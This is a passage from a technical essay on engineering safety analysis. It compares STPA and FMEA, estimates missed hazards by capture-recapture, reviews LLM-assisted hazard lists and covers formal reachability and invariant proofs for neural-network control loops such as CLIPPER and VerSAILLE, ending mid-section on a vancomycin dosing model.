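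In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, who had no part in developing STPA, compared the two methods on a car system that warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One of them had already analysed the system with STPA and listed 22 hazards. Another, with long experience in industry, applied FMEA without looking at that analysis and listed 21. In their text they count 13 shared hazards, 9 found only with STPA and 8 found only with FMEA. Their detailed matching gives 11 shared hazards and 11 found only with STPA, because two of the STPA hazards each correspond to a pair of FMEA entries.

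On either count, FMEA found 8 hazards that STPA missed. In one, which had the joint highest risk score in the FMEA, the driver's manual brake fails to take over from the automatic one. In another, an attacker impersonates a sensor. STPA produced more detailed causes than FMEA did. Of the hazards that only one method found, all those caused by interactions between components came from STPA. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the methods complement each other.

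This is hard to reconcile with the handbook's "all", although the handbook refers to causal scenarios, which are not quite the same as hazards. It also doesn't show that STPA cannot find the missing eight. Pressing the brake pedal is a command from the driver, and an analyst who included it in the control structure would have to ask what happens if the car doesn't carry it out. Because each method had only one analyst, what the method missed can't be separated from what the analyst missed.

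Teikari ran no experiment, but his review describes further cases. Researchers from MIT and the Japanese space agency, including Leveson, applied STPA to a cargo spacecraft and found all the causes in the existing fault tree, plus others. An STPA of the emergency shutdown system at Canada's Darlington nuclear plant found more hazards than an earlier FMEA had, though none of the extra hazards was particularly significant. Teikari thinks STPA should "theoretically" find everything FMEA finds and more, but he notes that there was little experience with STPA that did not involve Leveson or her students.

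Teikari also mentions a test with a much better standard of comparison. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, had analysts apply several methods to a real reactor design. A plant of that design had suffered an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only those using STPA found a scenario for it. The accident was at least one known item on the true list, and the analysts could not have used hindsight to find it. But it was only one accident, and Teikari takes the account from *An STPA Primer*, a guide from Leveson's group.

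None of these comparisons shows whether two teams using STPA would reach the same results. No two groups of students applied the same method to the same system, and the car study had only one STPA analyst. Sulaman and colleagues think it very likely that analysts with the same information would get different results, and they suggest repeating the comparison with two or more teams of three or four people each. A gap of 8 or 11 hazards between two methods is hard to interpret until we know how much the results of two STPA teams differ.

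### Estimating what two teams both missed

Repeating an analysis with a separate team could also give a rough estimate of how many hazards are still missing. Ecologists use a technique called capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many of a second catch already have marks. The technique works for hazards too, with the hazards that both teams found taking the place of the marked fish in the second catch.

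Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, another finds 35, and 28 are on both lists. The second team found 28 of the first team's 40, or 70%. If it found 70% of all the hazards there are, its 35 must be 70% of the total, which makes the total 50. In general, for lists of length $n_1$ and $n_2$ with $m$ items in common, the estimate is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 35}{28} = 50$$

The two lists together contain 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 different hazards, so about 3 of the estimated 50 are missing. Chance alone could move that estimate by about 4 in either direction.

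The calculation assumes that a hazard one team has found is no more likely than any other to be found by the second team. That is rarely true, because some hazards are obvious to everyone. For example, a system might have 100 hazards, half of them obvious and half obscure. Working independently, each team finds 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the obscure ones. Each then has 40 + 10 = 50 hazards, and on average they share 32 obvious ones and 2 obscure ones. The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74. Since the teams have found 66 different hazards, they would conclude that about 8 are missing, when the real number is 34.

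A complete blind spot is worse, because it doesn't affect the estimate at all. If neither team knows that a fast infusion is dangerous, the estimate is the same whether there are no such hazards or twenty, so it is best treated as a minimum. A high estimate of missing hazards means the analysis probably needs more work, but a low one is only weak reassurance.

One error makes the estimate too high. If two teams describe the same hazard so differently that nobody matches the descriptions, the overlap looks too small. In the car study, the estimate changes with how the hazards are matched. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21, with 13 shared, so the formula gives about 36 in all. Merging the FMEA entries that match the same STPA hazard leaves 19 entries and 11 shared, which gives 38. The two lists contain 30 different hazards, so the estimate of what both analyses missed is 6 on the first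 count and 8 on the second. Sulaman and colleagues did not make this calculation.

They do say that both lists may have missed hazards, because neither included one that they classed as human error. They suggest that this is because the system needs little from the driver. But they also say that a driver who intervenes during automatic braking deactivates collision avoidance for that event, so a driver who barely touches the pedal might cancel braking that the car needs.

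Teams that want a useful estimate should therefore draw their control structures separately. If two teams start from the same diagram and it omits the pharmacist, both will miss the pharmacist. Recruiting the teams from different professions would also help, since two groups of control engineers probably overlook much the same things.

### Analyses written with language models

An STPA can quickly become too large for a small team. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that the analysis of a system with 20 commands could have to cover 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. They tested whether OpenAI's language model GPT-4o could write them.

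Their example was the aircraft brake system from the STPA handbook. They gave the model a picture of the control structure, the losses and hazards, and a few sample entries. People familiar with STPA then sorted its output into three groups:

| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| 50 loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

By the study's own definition, at most 27 of the 50 loss scenarios were useful, rather than 49. The researchers' prompt included hazards that the handbook gives for other systems, such as a satellite and a nuclear power plant, and 22 of the scenarios concerned these hazards. One was a satellite communication error that prevents the collection of scientific data, which has nothing to do with aircraft brakes. The reviewers marked all 22 correct and useful. Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend this by arguing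 that a loss scenario may be linked to a hazard without being linked to a particular command. But they had defined an incorrect scenario as one that does not pertain to the system or its environment, which would exclude all 22.

The researchers did not measure omissions, which matter more for completeness than wrong entries because a reviewer can delete a wrong entry but may not notice a missing one. They do acknowledge that the model may have seen the handbook during training, and they report weaker results from earlier studies, in which about half or fewer of the model's outputs were correct.

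In a smaller task, GPT-4o had to decide which of the handbook's hazards could lead to which losses, for 75 possible pairs. It found every link in the handbook and proposed others, including several that the researchers found the handbook should have included. For example, the handbook didn't link radiation reaching someone who isn't a patient to the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient". Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure because the experts' own lists have gaps.

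Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to help them list 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards for an app that recommends hiking trails. Deriving the hazards from the losses took the model a few minutes and cost under two dollars. They then merged similar entries, with the model's help, until 50 hazards remained. A small team might well miss some of these, such as sending hikers into ecologically sensitive areas. Others are not hazards in STPA's sense, such as "System lacks a centralized dashboard", which describes a missing solution. They argue for the approach and illustrate it but do not measure its accuracy.

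Newer models may well make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but we would still need to measure what they miss. One way would be to repeat the reactor test, with analysts and models looking for accidents that are in neither the prompt nor the training data. For a capture-recapture estimate, pairing a model with a team of nurses and pharmacists would be a better test than using two runs of one model in place of two teams. The two runs share their training, so they probably miss the same hazards, and a large overlap between them would make the list seem nearly complete even if it wasn't.

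### Whether a hazard analysis can be proved wrong

A sceptic can object that no evidence could refute an STPA. If an accident follows a listed scenario, the analysts were right. If it follows an unlisted one, defenders of STPA can blame the analysts rather than the method. If there is no accident, they can credit the constraints. The categories are also so broad that almost any accident fits one of them afterwards, since nearly every accident involves something wrong with a command, a measurement or somebody's beliefs.

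The sceptic can add that an estimate of probability can at least be refuted. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. They use the case to show how a safeguard can fail along with the part it guards against, but the malfunctions also made it obvious that the estimate was badly wrong. An STPA contains no number that events could refute so clearly.

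Part of the objection is mistaken. Engineers can test individual entries in an STPA, for example by simulating UCA-2 to see whether an out-of-date blood level leads to an overdose. A single accident with an unlisted cause would refute the claim that a list is complete. Leaving out probabilities is also defensible where nobody has a sound basis for them, as with software design errors, which do not occur at random the way worn parts break.

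The sceptic is right that a method has not been tested if every success is credited to it and every failure is blamed on its users. A fair test would set the criteria in advance. The hospital would freeze the list before the dosing controller treats its first patient, and someone other than the analysts would compare every later overdose or missed dose with it. A loose resemblance should not count as a match. The pattern "the concentration is low, but the blood level does not show it" covers any faulty measurement, so it would fit many incidents that nobody had foreseen. A stricter rule is to count an incident as foreseen only if properly enforcing one of the constraints on the frozen list would have prevented it.

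## Proving a closed loop safe for a fixed time with reachable sets

Unlike a list of hazards, a proof covers every case in its model. The most direct proof about a control loop uses reachability analysis. A program computes all the states the modelled loop could be in after one step, then two, and so on for a fixed number of steps. If none of these states is unsafe, the modelled loop is safe for that long.

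### The network alone and the whole loop

In open-loop verification, engineers choose a range of inputs to the network alone and prove a property of its outputs, for example that the dosing network orders no vancomycin whenever the blood level is above the safe limit. In closed-loop verification, they prove a property of the network and the plant model together over many steps. This is harder because each command changes the state, and the new state is the network's next input. Imprecision in the result for one step therefore carries into the next and grows.

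Open-loop tools can handle larger networks, and the best are fast. On one series of related problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), α,β-CROWN finished each proof in under 6 seconds, while three other tools took between 10 seconds and two minutes. Some recent progress on closed loops comes from using α,β-CROWN's methods.

A water tank with a controller is a closed loop simple enough to work through by hand. The water is $x$ metres deep. Every minute, the controller sets a drain to $\max(0, x-1)$, and the level falls by half that setting. The function $\max(0, \cdot)$, known as ReLU, is a standard building block of neural networks, so this controller is a network with a single neuron. If the level drops to 0.5 metres or less, the pump runs dry.

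### What the proof has to establish

A closed-loop claim needs all of the following:

| Item | Symbol | In the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted starting states | $I$ | Levels from 2 to 3 metres |
| Permitted disturbances | $W$ | None |
| Controller | $u$ | $\max(0, x-1)$ |
| Plant model | $f$ | $x - 0.5\,u(x)$ |
| Horizon (number of steps) | $T$ | 2 |
| Unsafe states | $A$ | Levels of 0.5 metres or less |
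| Goal states | $G$ | Levels from 1 to 1.6 metres |

The reachable set $X_t$ contains every state the loop can be in after $t$ steps. It starts as $X_0 = I$ and grows or shrinks according to

$$X_{t+1} = \{\, f(x, u(x), w) : x \in X_t,\ w \in W \,\}$$

In these terms, the avoid property from section 1 is

$$X_t \cap A = \emptyset \quad \text{for every } t = 0, 1, \dots, T$$

For the reach property, let $X_t(x_0)$ be the reachable set from the single starting state $x_0$. Then

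$$\text{for every } x_0 \in I \text{ there is a } t \le T \text{ with } X_t(x_0) \subseteq G$$

The loop may reach the goal at different times from different starting states, but for each starting state there must be a step at which the loop is in the goal whatever the disturbances have been. The loop need not stay there afterwards. *Closing the Loop* counts a loop as safe only if it has both properties. Engineers who only need the loop to avoid certain states can make every state a goal state, and the reach property then holds automatically.

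The proof holds only up to its horizon. With a dose every 12 hours, a 50-step proof would cover 25 days of vancomycin but not the 51st dose. A proof for unlimited time needs an invariant.

The tank's level starts above 1 metre, so the drain is open and the next level is $x - 0.5(x-1) = 0.5x + 0.5$. Levels in [2, 3] therefore move to [1.5, 2] after one step and to [1.25, 1.5] after two. The pump never runs dry, and every run is in the goal after two steps.

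### Over-approximation

Computing the exact reachable sets is generally intractable for a larger network and a nonlinear plant model. Verification tools instead compute an over-approximation, a set $\hat{X}_t$ that is guaranteed to contain $X_t$. If $\hat{X}_t$ contains no unsafe state, neither does $X_t$.

The loop may be safe even if $\hat{X}_t$ contains unsafe states, because it may never reach them. In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) therefore have their program return only PROVEN or UNKNOWN. They stress that UNKNOWN carries no information, since it occurs both for unsafe loops and for safe ones with loose bounds. Showing that a loop is unsafe requires finding an actual run that reaches an unsafe state, so α,β-CROWN usually searches for such a counterexample first and attempts a proof only if it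 finds none.

The simplest over-approximation keeps a separate interval for each quantity. In the tank, the level starts in [2, 3], so the drain setting is in [1, 2] and the level falls by between 0.5 and 1. The next level is therefore between 2 − 1 = 1 and 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. From [1, 2.5], the drain setting is in [0, 1.5], so the level falls by between 0 and 0.75. After two steps, the level is in [0.25, 2.5].

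That interval includes levels below 0.5, so the attempt is inconclusive even though the tank is safe. The figure of 0.25 comes from combining a level of 1 metre with the drain setting for 2.5 metres. The tank cannot be at both levels at once, but the separate intervals no longer show which setting belongs to which level.

The program can fix this by keeping the link between the level and the command. If it writes the command as $x - 1$ instead of "something between 1 and 2", it can subtract before it takes the range. The result, $0.5x + 0.5$, gives the true sets [1.5, 2] and [1.25, 1.5].

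### Linear bound propagation

In that calculation the drain was always open. When a neuron could be either on or off, no single straight line describes its output exactly, so verification tools bound the output between two lines.

Suppose the tank's level $x$ could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.6 metres. The drain setting $u$ is 0 up to 1 metre and then rises to 0.6 at 1.6 metres. The line joining the two ends of its graph lies on or above the graph, so $u \le 0.6(x - 0.6)$. Any line $\alpha(x-1)$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 lies on or below the graph, so $u \ge \alpha(x-1)$.

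The lowest next level depends on the most the drain could release, so the program uses the upper line:

$$x' \;\ge\; x - 0.5 \times 0.6\,(x - 0.6) \;=\; 0.7x + 0.18$$

This is smallest at $x = 0.6$, where it equals 0.6, so the pump is safe for another step. Plain intervals would give a lowest level of 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, which would not prove the pump safe.

The program uses the lower line to bound the highest next level. With $\alpha = 0$ the bound is 1.6, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is 1.3, which is exact. Every choice of $\alpha$ gives a valid bound, so a program can adjust $\alpha$ to tighten it. This adjustable slope is the α in α,β-CROWN.

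In a network with many layers, the program works backwards from the quantity it wants to bound. It replaces the neurons in the last layer with their lines, then those in the layer before, until only the inputs remain. It uses the lower line for a neuron that raises the quantity and the upper line for one that reduces it. The result is a linear formula that never exceeds the true value for any permitted input, and its minimum is at a corner of the input box. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, this calculation takes about as long as the backward pass used to train a network.

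### Branch-and-bound

Linear bounds can still be too loose, because the errors add up over many neurons and many steps. Branch-and-bound tightens them by cutting the problem into smaller pieces:

1. The program computes bounds over the whole box of permitted states.
2. If the bounds prove the property, that box is finished. If the program finds a run that violates the property, it stops, because the property is false.
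3. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and repeats the procedure on each half.

The proof is complete when no boxes are left. If computing time runs out first, the result is inconclusive. Cutting a box into smaller ones helps because straight lines fit a curve better over a shorter range, and because many neurons are always on or always off within a small box.

One cut is enough to rescue even the plain intervals in the tank:

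| Method | Level after 1 step | Level after 2 steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True sets | [1.5, 2] | [1.25, 1.5] | Safe |
| Plain intervals from [2, 3] | [1, 2.5] | [0.25, 2.5] | Inconclusive |
| Plain intervals from [2, 2.5] | [1.25, 2] | [0.75, 1.875] | Proved safe |
| Plain intervals from [2.5, 3] | [1.5, 2.25] | [0.875, 2] | Proved safe |

The computation needed for cutting grows quickly with the number of state variables. Halving each of 12 variables once makes 4,096 boxes, and halving each of them twice makes almost 17 million. Graphics processors help because they can bound tens of thousands of boxes at the same time. It also helps to cut the inputs that most affect the bound. One rule is to multiply the width of each input by its coefficient in the linear bound and cut the input with the largest product.

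### CLIPPER

CLIPPER, which three Stanford researchers presented in *Closing the Loop* in September 2026, applies branch-and-bound to the whole loop. It chains a copy of the network and the plant model for each time step, so it can bound the state at step 50 by a linear formula in the starting state and the disturbances.

The plant model is the hard part to bound. In a simple car model, for instance, the change in position depends on the speed multiplied by the cosine of the heading. Open-loop tools bound the multiplication and the cosine separately and combine the results. CLIPPER instead lays a grid over speed and heading, encloses the whole expression between values at the grid points, and fits one plane below it and one above. When it cuts a box along the grid, it fits new planes to each part, and these are never looser than the old ones. In a test on the car model, CLIPPER's planes gave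 a reachable set 3.3 times as large as the separate bounds did, but the computation took a seventh of the time.

CLIPPER can also split the set of states at an intermediate step, which has no counterpart in open-loop verification. With the same total of 96 pieces, this made the final reachable set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states. CLIPPER can also split a neuron's range, but it never did so on the competition problems. In one controller with 500 neurons, only 7 could be either on or off in the first pass. Most of the looseness in the bounds came from the plant model.

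By default, CLIPPER draws a box around the reachable set after each step and starts the next step from that box. It links the steps only if this fails. Boxes take little computation but fit badly when the set rotates. A square turned by 45 degrees needs an upright box of twice its area, so boxing the set after each of ten such turns would multiply the area by 1,024. CORA, a rival tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses zonotopes, shapes that can turn with the set.

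### Results on the competition problems

ARCH-COMP is a friendly yearly competition for verifying control loops. *Closing the Loop* tested CLIPPER and five other tools on the 12 problems in its 2025 neural-network category, which have at most 12 state variables and 50 steps. Nobody found a violation of eight of the properties. The table gives the time in seconds each tool took to prove each of these eight, with a dash where it produced no proof.

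| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – | 12.0 |
| Cart (TORA 1) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | – | 562.0 |
| Car (Unicycle) | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – | 3,941.0 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 | – |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | – | – | – |
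| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | – | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – | – | – | – |

The remaining tool, OVERTVerify, proved the same three properties as OvertPoly and took longer on each.

In the cruise control problem, the car ahead brakes abruptly, and the following car must keep a distance of at least 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel at its own speed. CLIPPER took half a second to prove that it does so for the next 5 seconds, from every starting state in the permitted range.

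CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 problems and CORA solved 8. CLIPPER's 10 include all four problems whose property is false, where "solving" meant computing the reachable sets. Proofs matter more for a safety argument, and CLIPPER certified six of the eight true properties, while CORA certified five. CLIPPER was the fastest tool on six of the 10 problems it solved, but only two of those six were proofs. CORA was faster on the car and on both navigation problems, where the heading changes and boxes fit the reachable sets poorly.

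The largest problem CLIPPER solved, an airplane with 12 state variables, is one of the four whose property is false. No tool in the comparison proved a property of any loop with more than six state variables.

The failure on spacecraft docking, which has only four variables, suggests that something besides the number of variables makes a problem hard. Part of the reason may be that its starting positions span 36 units in each direction. The car problem starts from a square only 0.05 units wide, with similarly narrow ranges of heading and speed. Covering a square one unit wide would take 400 such proofs, or almost 9 hours for CLIPPER at 79 seconds each, and would still cover only one narrow range of headings and speeds. The dosing loop also has to work over wide ranges, including those of age and weight.

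The competition's plant models run in continuous time, but every tool in this comparison used a discrete-time version. The results therefore can't be treated as competition scores, and a tool that failed here might succeed on the original problem. A proof about the discrete-time model also may not hold for the continuous process. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a later round of the competition, with four tools, including CORA and CROWN-Reach, on 12 problems.

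### Working backwards from the unsafe states

A program can also start from the unsafe states and work out which earlier states could lead to them. In the tank, a level of 0.5 metres or less can only follow from a level of 0.5 metres or less, because the drain is closed below 1 metre and never takes a higher level below 1. With the plain intervals, the level after one step is in [1, 2.5]. None of those levels can lead to a dry pump one step later, so the tank is safe for two steps, and proving this doesn't require the forward calculation that failed.

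*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines the two directions in this way. Disturbances complicate the backward part, because one state can then lead to several others. To prove an avoid property, the program has to find every state that *may* lead to an unsafe one, so its set can include extra states but can't miss any. For a reach property, the set can be incomplete, but every state in it *must* lead to the goal.

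Working backwards through a network is hard because many inputs can produce the same command. FABRIC searches the whole operating range for states that might lead to the target, draws a box around them, then searches again inside that box, where its bounds are tighter. On a six-variable aircraft problem, repeating this made the box about 200 times smaller.

Backward steps require more computation, so FABRIC uses only a few of them. For a car problem with 50 steps, it took 47 forward and 3 backward. Forward analysis alone needed 1,158 to 2,928 seconds, depending on network size, while FABRIC proved the avoid property in 260 to 409 seconds. FABRIC needs a separate run for each property, whereas one forward run covers both, but even counting both runs it was roughly two to four times faster on the car. It took about twice as long as forward analysis on the aircraft, and the slowdown was larger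 on an easy cart problem. The method seems worth trying when forward analysis performs poorly, but it is not a general improvement.

### Tighter bounds and networks with memory

Many tools approximate curved functions with Taylor polynomials, which are extremely accurate near one point but can be very inaccurate over a wide set. Xie and Alanwar used Chebyshev polynomials instead, which keep the error small across the whole set. This change alone moved two of their six test cases from UNKNOWN to PROVEN. In both, the Taylor bounds had blown up after about 20 of the 100 steps, although 50,000 simulated runs were all safe.

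Both cases were small oscillators without a trained network. For loops with smooth network controllers, the largest certifiable starting set was 5% to 67% wider than with Taylor polynomials. There was no gain for a ReLU controller, because a ReLU is already made of straight pieces.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, analyze networks with memory, such as a dosing controller that uses earlier blood levels. They compute exact forward and backward reachable sets by recording whether each uncertain ReLU is on or off. The number of combinations grows quickly, so they let the user set a limit. The program then treats the ReLUs that matter most exactly and bounds the rest between straight lines. The plant model is itself a recurrent network that approximates the real process, so even the exact sets are exact only for that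 model.

### Cameras and language models

The dosing network is small enough for these tools. It has about 9,000 trained numbers, and the largest network in the table's successful proofs has about 21,000. A controller that uses a camera is much harder to prove safe, because its input is an image with thousands of pixels and the plant model has to describe what the camera would see in every state.

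*Closing the Loop* includes one such case, an emergency braking system that Cai, Fan and Bak studied in 2025. The car has only two state variables, its speed and its distance from a stationary obstacle. A second neural network replaces the camera and generates an image for each distance, with four extra inputs that vary the image slightly. Cai and colleagues divided the possible speeds and distances into 10,000 cells. They found neither a crash in simulation nor a proof of safety for 3,868 of these cells.

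After 120 hours on a high-end graphics processor, CLIPPER settled 1,116 of those cells and left 2,752 undecided, over a quarter of all the cells. Most of the gain seems to have come from a simple physical argument that doesn't involve the network. The car loses some speed to drag even if the controller never brakes, so from certain cells it would stop in time anyway. Any proof for the other cells applies to generated images rather than photographs of a road.

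Language models are much further from such proofs. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 8 million times as many as the largest network in the successful proofs. Even a program that could handle a network of that size would need a plant model and a precise set of unsafe states, and nobody has either for an AI agent that writes a company's software.

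## Proving a closed loop safe for all time with invariants

A reachability proof gets harder to extend with every step, because overestimates of the reachable set compound. If every step made the set 5% too large, it would be about 11 times too large after 50 steps and nearly 40 billion times too large after 500. Some loops pull states together fast enough to cancel this growth, but many don't. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues note in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) that reachability tools rarely get past a few hundred steps.

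A proof that covers a few hundred steps would be enough for a course of antibiotics, but not for a car's cruise control. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that the safety of cruise control must not depend on the length of the trip. With an invariant, engineers only have to check a single step to prove safety for any number of steps.

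### What an invariant has to do

An invariant is a condition that, once true, stays true at every later step. Let $S$ be the set of states that satisfy it. In the notation of section 4, the loop avoids the unsafe states $A$ forever if

$$I \subseteq S$$

$$f(x, u(x), w) \in S \quad \text{for every } x \in S \text{ and } w \in W$$

$$S \cap A = \emptyset$$

In words, every permitted starting state is in $S$, no step leads out of $S$, and $S$ contains no unsafe state. By induction, the loop is in $S$ after every step, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

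For the water tank in section 4, "the level is at least 1 metre" is an invariant. The level starts between 2 and 3 metres. If the level $x$ is at least 1 metre, the next level is $0.5x + 0.5$, which is also at least 1 metre. The pump runs dry only at 0.5 metres or less, so it never runs dry.

The safety property itself often fails as an invariant. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another, closing at 20 metres per second, and can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop closing, so it will crash within a few seconds, even though "the gap is more than zero" is true now. A workable invariant has to include the speed, for example "the gap is more than $v^2/10$", where $v$ is the closing speed. Finding such a condition is usually the hard part. If a proposed invariant fails the check, the loop may still be safe, and the engineers have to look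 for a better invariant.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function $B$ that describes an invariant by its sign. For a loop that moves in steps, it has to satisfy three conditions:

$$B(x) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in I$$

$$B(x) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in A$$

$$B(f(x, u(x), w)) \le 0 \quad \text{whenever } B(x) \le 0 \text{ and } w \in W$$

The invariant is the set where $B$ is zero or negative. In continuous time, one version of the third condition requires $B$ to be falling wherever it equals zero, so no run can cross the boundary. In the tank, $B(x) = 1 - x$ works because each step halves $B$ while the drain is open.

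Engineers can write $B$ down as a formula or train a neural network as $B$. Training uses sampled states, so at best it makes the conditions hold at those states. In the tank, training might produce $B(x) = 1.2 - x$, which sets the boundary at 1.2 metres. The conditions would hold at every sample from 1.4 metres upwards. But a level of 1.3 metres leads to 1.15, which is across the boundary, so the candidate is wrong even though the tank is still safe.

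A verifier has to look for such states everywhere, including between the samples. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* explains how to do this by combining the certificate, the controller and the plant model into one function of the state. α,β-CROWN then checks that function by branch-and-bound, and a trainer can use any counterexample to improve the candidate. The tutorial's worked example has two state variables and uses a Lyapunov function, a related kind of certificate which shows that a system settles at a target state. The program checks that the function's value falls by at least a tenth at every step, apart from a tiny tolerance.

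Learned certificates have been hard to verify at scale. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues found that nobody had done this for continuous-time processes beyond simple linear controllers. The tutorial tries to get further by using graphics processors.

### What the loop needs from the network

Another approach is to work out what condition the controller must meet for the loop to be safe, and then check that the network meets it. Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate this on a problem from 1990, in which a car has to stay on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step, the wind can change by up to 1 unit, and the position sensor can be off by up to 0.25. The network receives the last two sensor readings, $s_t$ and $s_{t-1}$, and outputs a change $y$ in the car's sideways velocity.

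If $p_t$ is the car's true distance from the centre line, the equations of motion give

$$p_{t+1} = 2p_t - p_{t-1} + y + (\text{change in wind})$$

The network has only the readings, and $2s_t - s_{t-1}$ can differ from $2p_t - p_{t-1}$ by up to 0.75. Suppose that the network always satisfies

$$|\,y + 2s_t - s_{t-1}\,| < 1.25$$

Then the next position is less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 units from the centre. If the last two positions were within 3 units, both readings were within 3.25, the range over which the network has to satisfy the condition. So "the last two positions were within 3 units" is an invariant, and the car always stays within 3 units of the centre.

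The condition on the network concerns one decision and two inputs, so an open-loop verifier can check it without modeling wind or time. If the developers retrain the network, they only have to repeat that check.

In general, the argument combines a proof that the network satisfies some condition $\psi$ with a proof that any controller satisfying $\psi$ makes the loop safe. Daggitt and colleagues wrote the second proof for the car in four proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of the mathematical proofs people write in them.

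### VerSAILLE

VerSAILLE, the method of Teuber and colleagues, derives $\psi$ from safety proofs that control engineers have already published. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that permits a range of commands in each state instead of choosing one. The engineers prove the envelope safe in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine commands with differential equations. In this logic, $[\alpha]\,\phi$ means that $\phi$ is true after every possible run of the program $\alpha$. A safety claim about a loop has the form

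$$\text{start} \rightarrow [(\text{controller};\ \text{plant})^*]\ \text{safe}$$

where the asterisk means "repeated any number of times". The method then works as follows:

1. The engineers prove this claim for the envelope in the proof assistant KeYmaera X, using an invariant $S$.
2. A tool called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that determines whether a given command is permitted in a given state.
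3. A network verifier searches $S$ for a state in which the network gives a command that the envelope does not permit.
4. If there is no such state, the loop with the network in place of the envelope is safe for all time.

The guarantee carries over because the envelope permits everything the network does in $S$. Suppose the car from the invariant example chooses its acceleration once a second. At a gap of 70 metres, the envelope permits it to keep closing at 20 metres per second, since a second later the gap will be 50 metres and it needs only 40. At 50 metres the envelope forbids this, because the gap would shrink to 30. A network that doesn't brake there fails the check. The network can choose the most comfortable or economical of the permitted commands.

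The braking distance depends on the square of the speed, but standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a second algorithm, Mosaic, which approximates each nonlinear condition with linear pieces, passes these to a standard verifier, and tests every apparent counterexample against the original condition. This test is exact, which is feasible because a ReLU network is linear within each of the small regions where the counterexamples lie.

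### Results on aircraft collision avoidance

Their main test used a set of neural networks for vertical collision avoidance, which other researchers had built for ACAS X, a warning system the US aviation authority was developing. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons and outputs an instruction for the pilot to climb, descend or refrain from doing so. The envelope and invariant came from an earlier proof by Jeannin and colleagues. A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

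Teuber and colleagues considered an intruder in level flight, up to 8,000 feet above or below the aircraft and 6 to 40 seconds before a possible near-collision. They treated each previous advisory as a separate case. A counterexample region is a set of states in which the network's new advisory breaks the envelope's rule.

| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
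| Do not climb | Safe | – | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Safe | – | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
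| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one of the unsafe cases, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then switches the instruction to a descent at the same rate, and the near-collision occurs six seconds later.

The two positive results have a narrow scope. They leave out the advisory "clear of conflict", and a partial search found counterexamples even in these two cases when the intruder was not in level flight. Each new advisory also becomes the previous advisory for the next decision, so a flight may pass from a safe case into an unsafe one. The negative results seem more useful because the method lists all the regions where the network goes wrong, so developers know where to retrain it or hand over to a backup controller.

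Similarly, a network that steers an airship through wind performed very well on average, but verification showed that unlikely gusts made it unsafe in large parts of its input range. Teuber and colleagues had verified networks of at most 270 ReLU neurons. They also joined the envelope proof to the network proof by hand, as Daggitt and colleagues point out, so no program checked that the two fit together.

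### The vancomycin model

Sirman and colleagues derived their condition on the dosing network directly from the drug equations. Their one-compartment model treats the body as a single volume $V_d$. The patient swallows a dose $D$, which enters the blood at a rate set by the absorption constant $k_a$ and leaves it at a rate set by the elimination constant $k_e$. After a time $t$, the dose contributes

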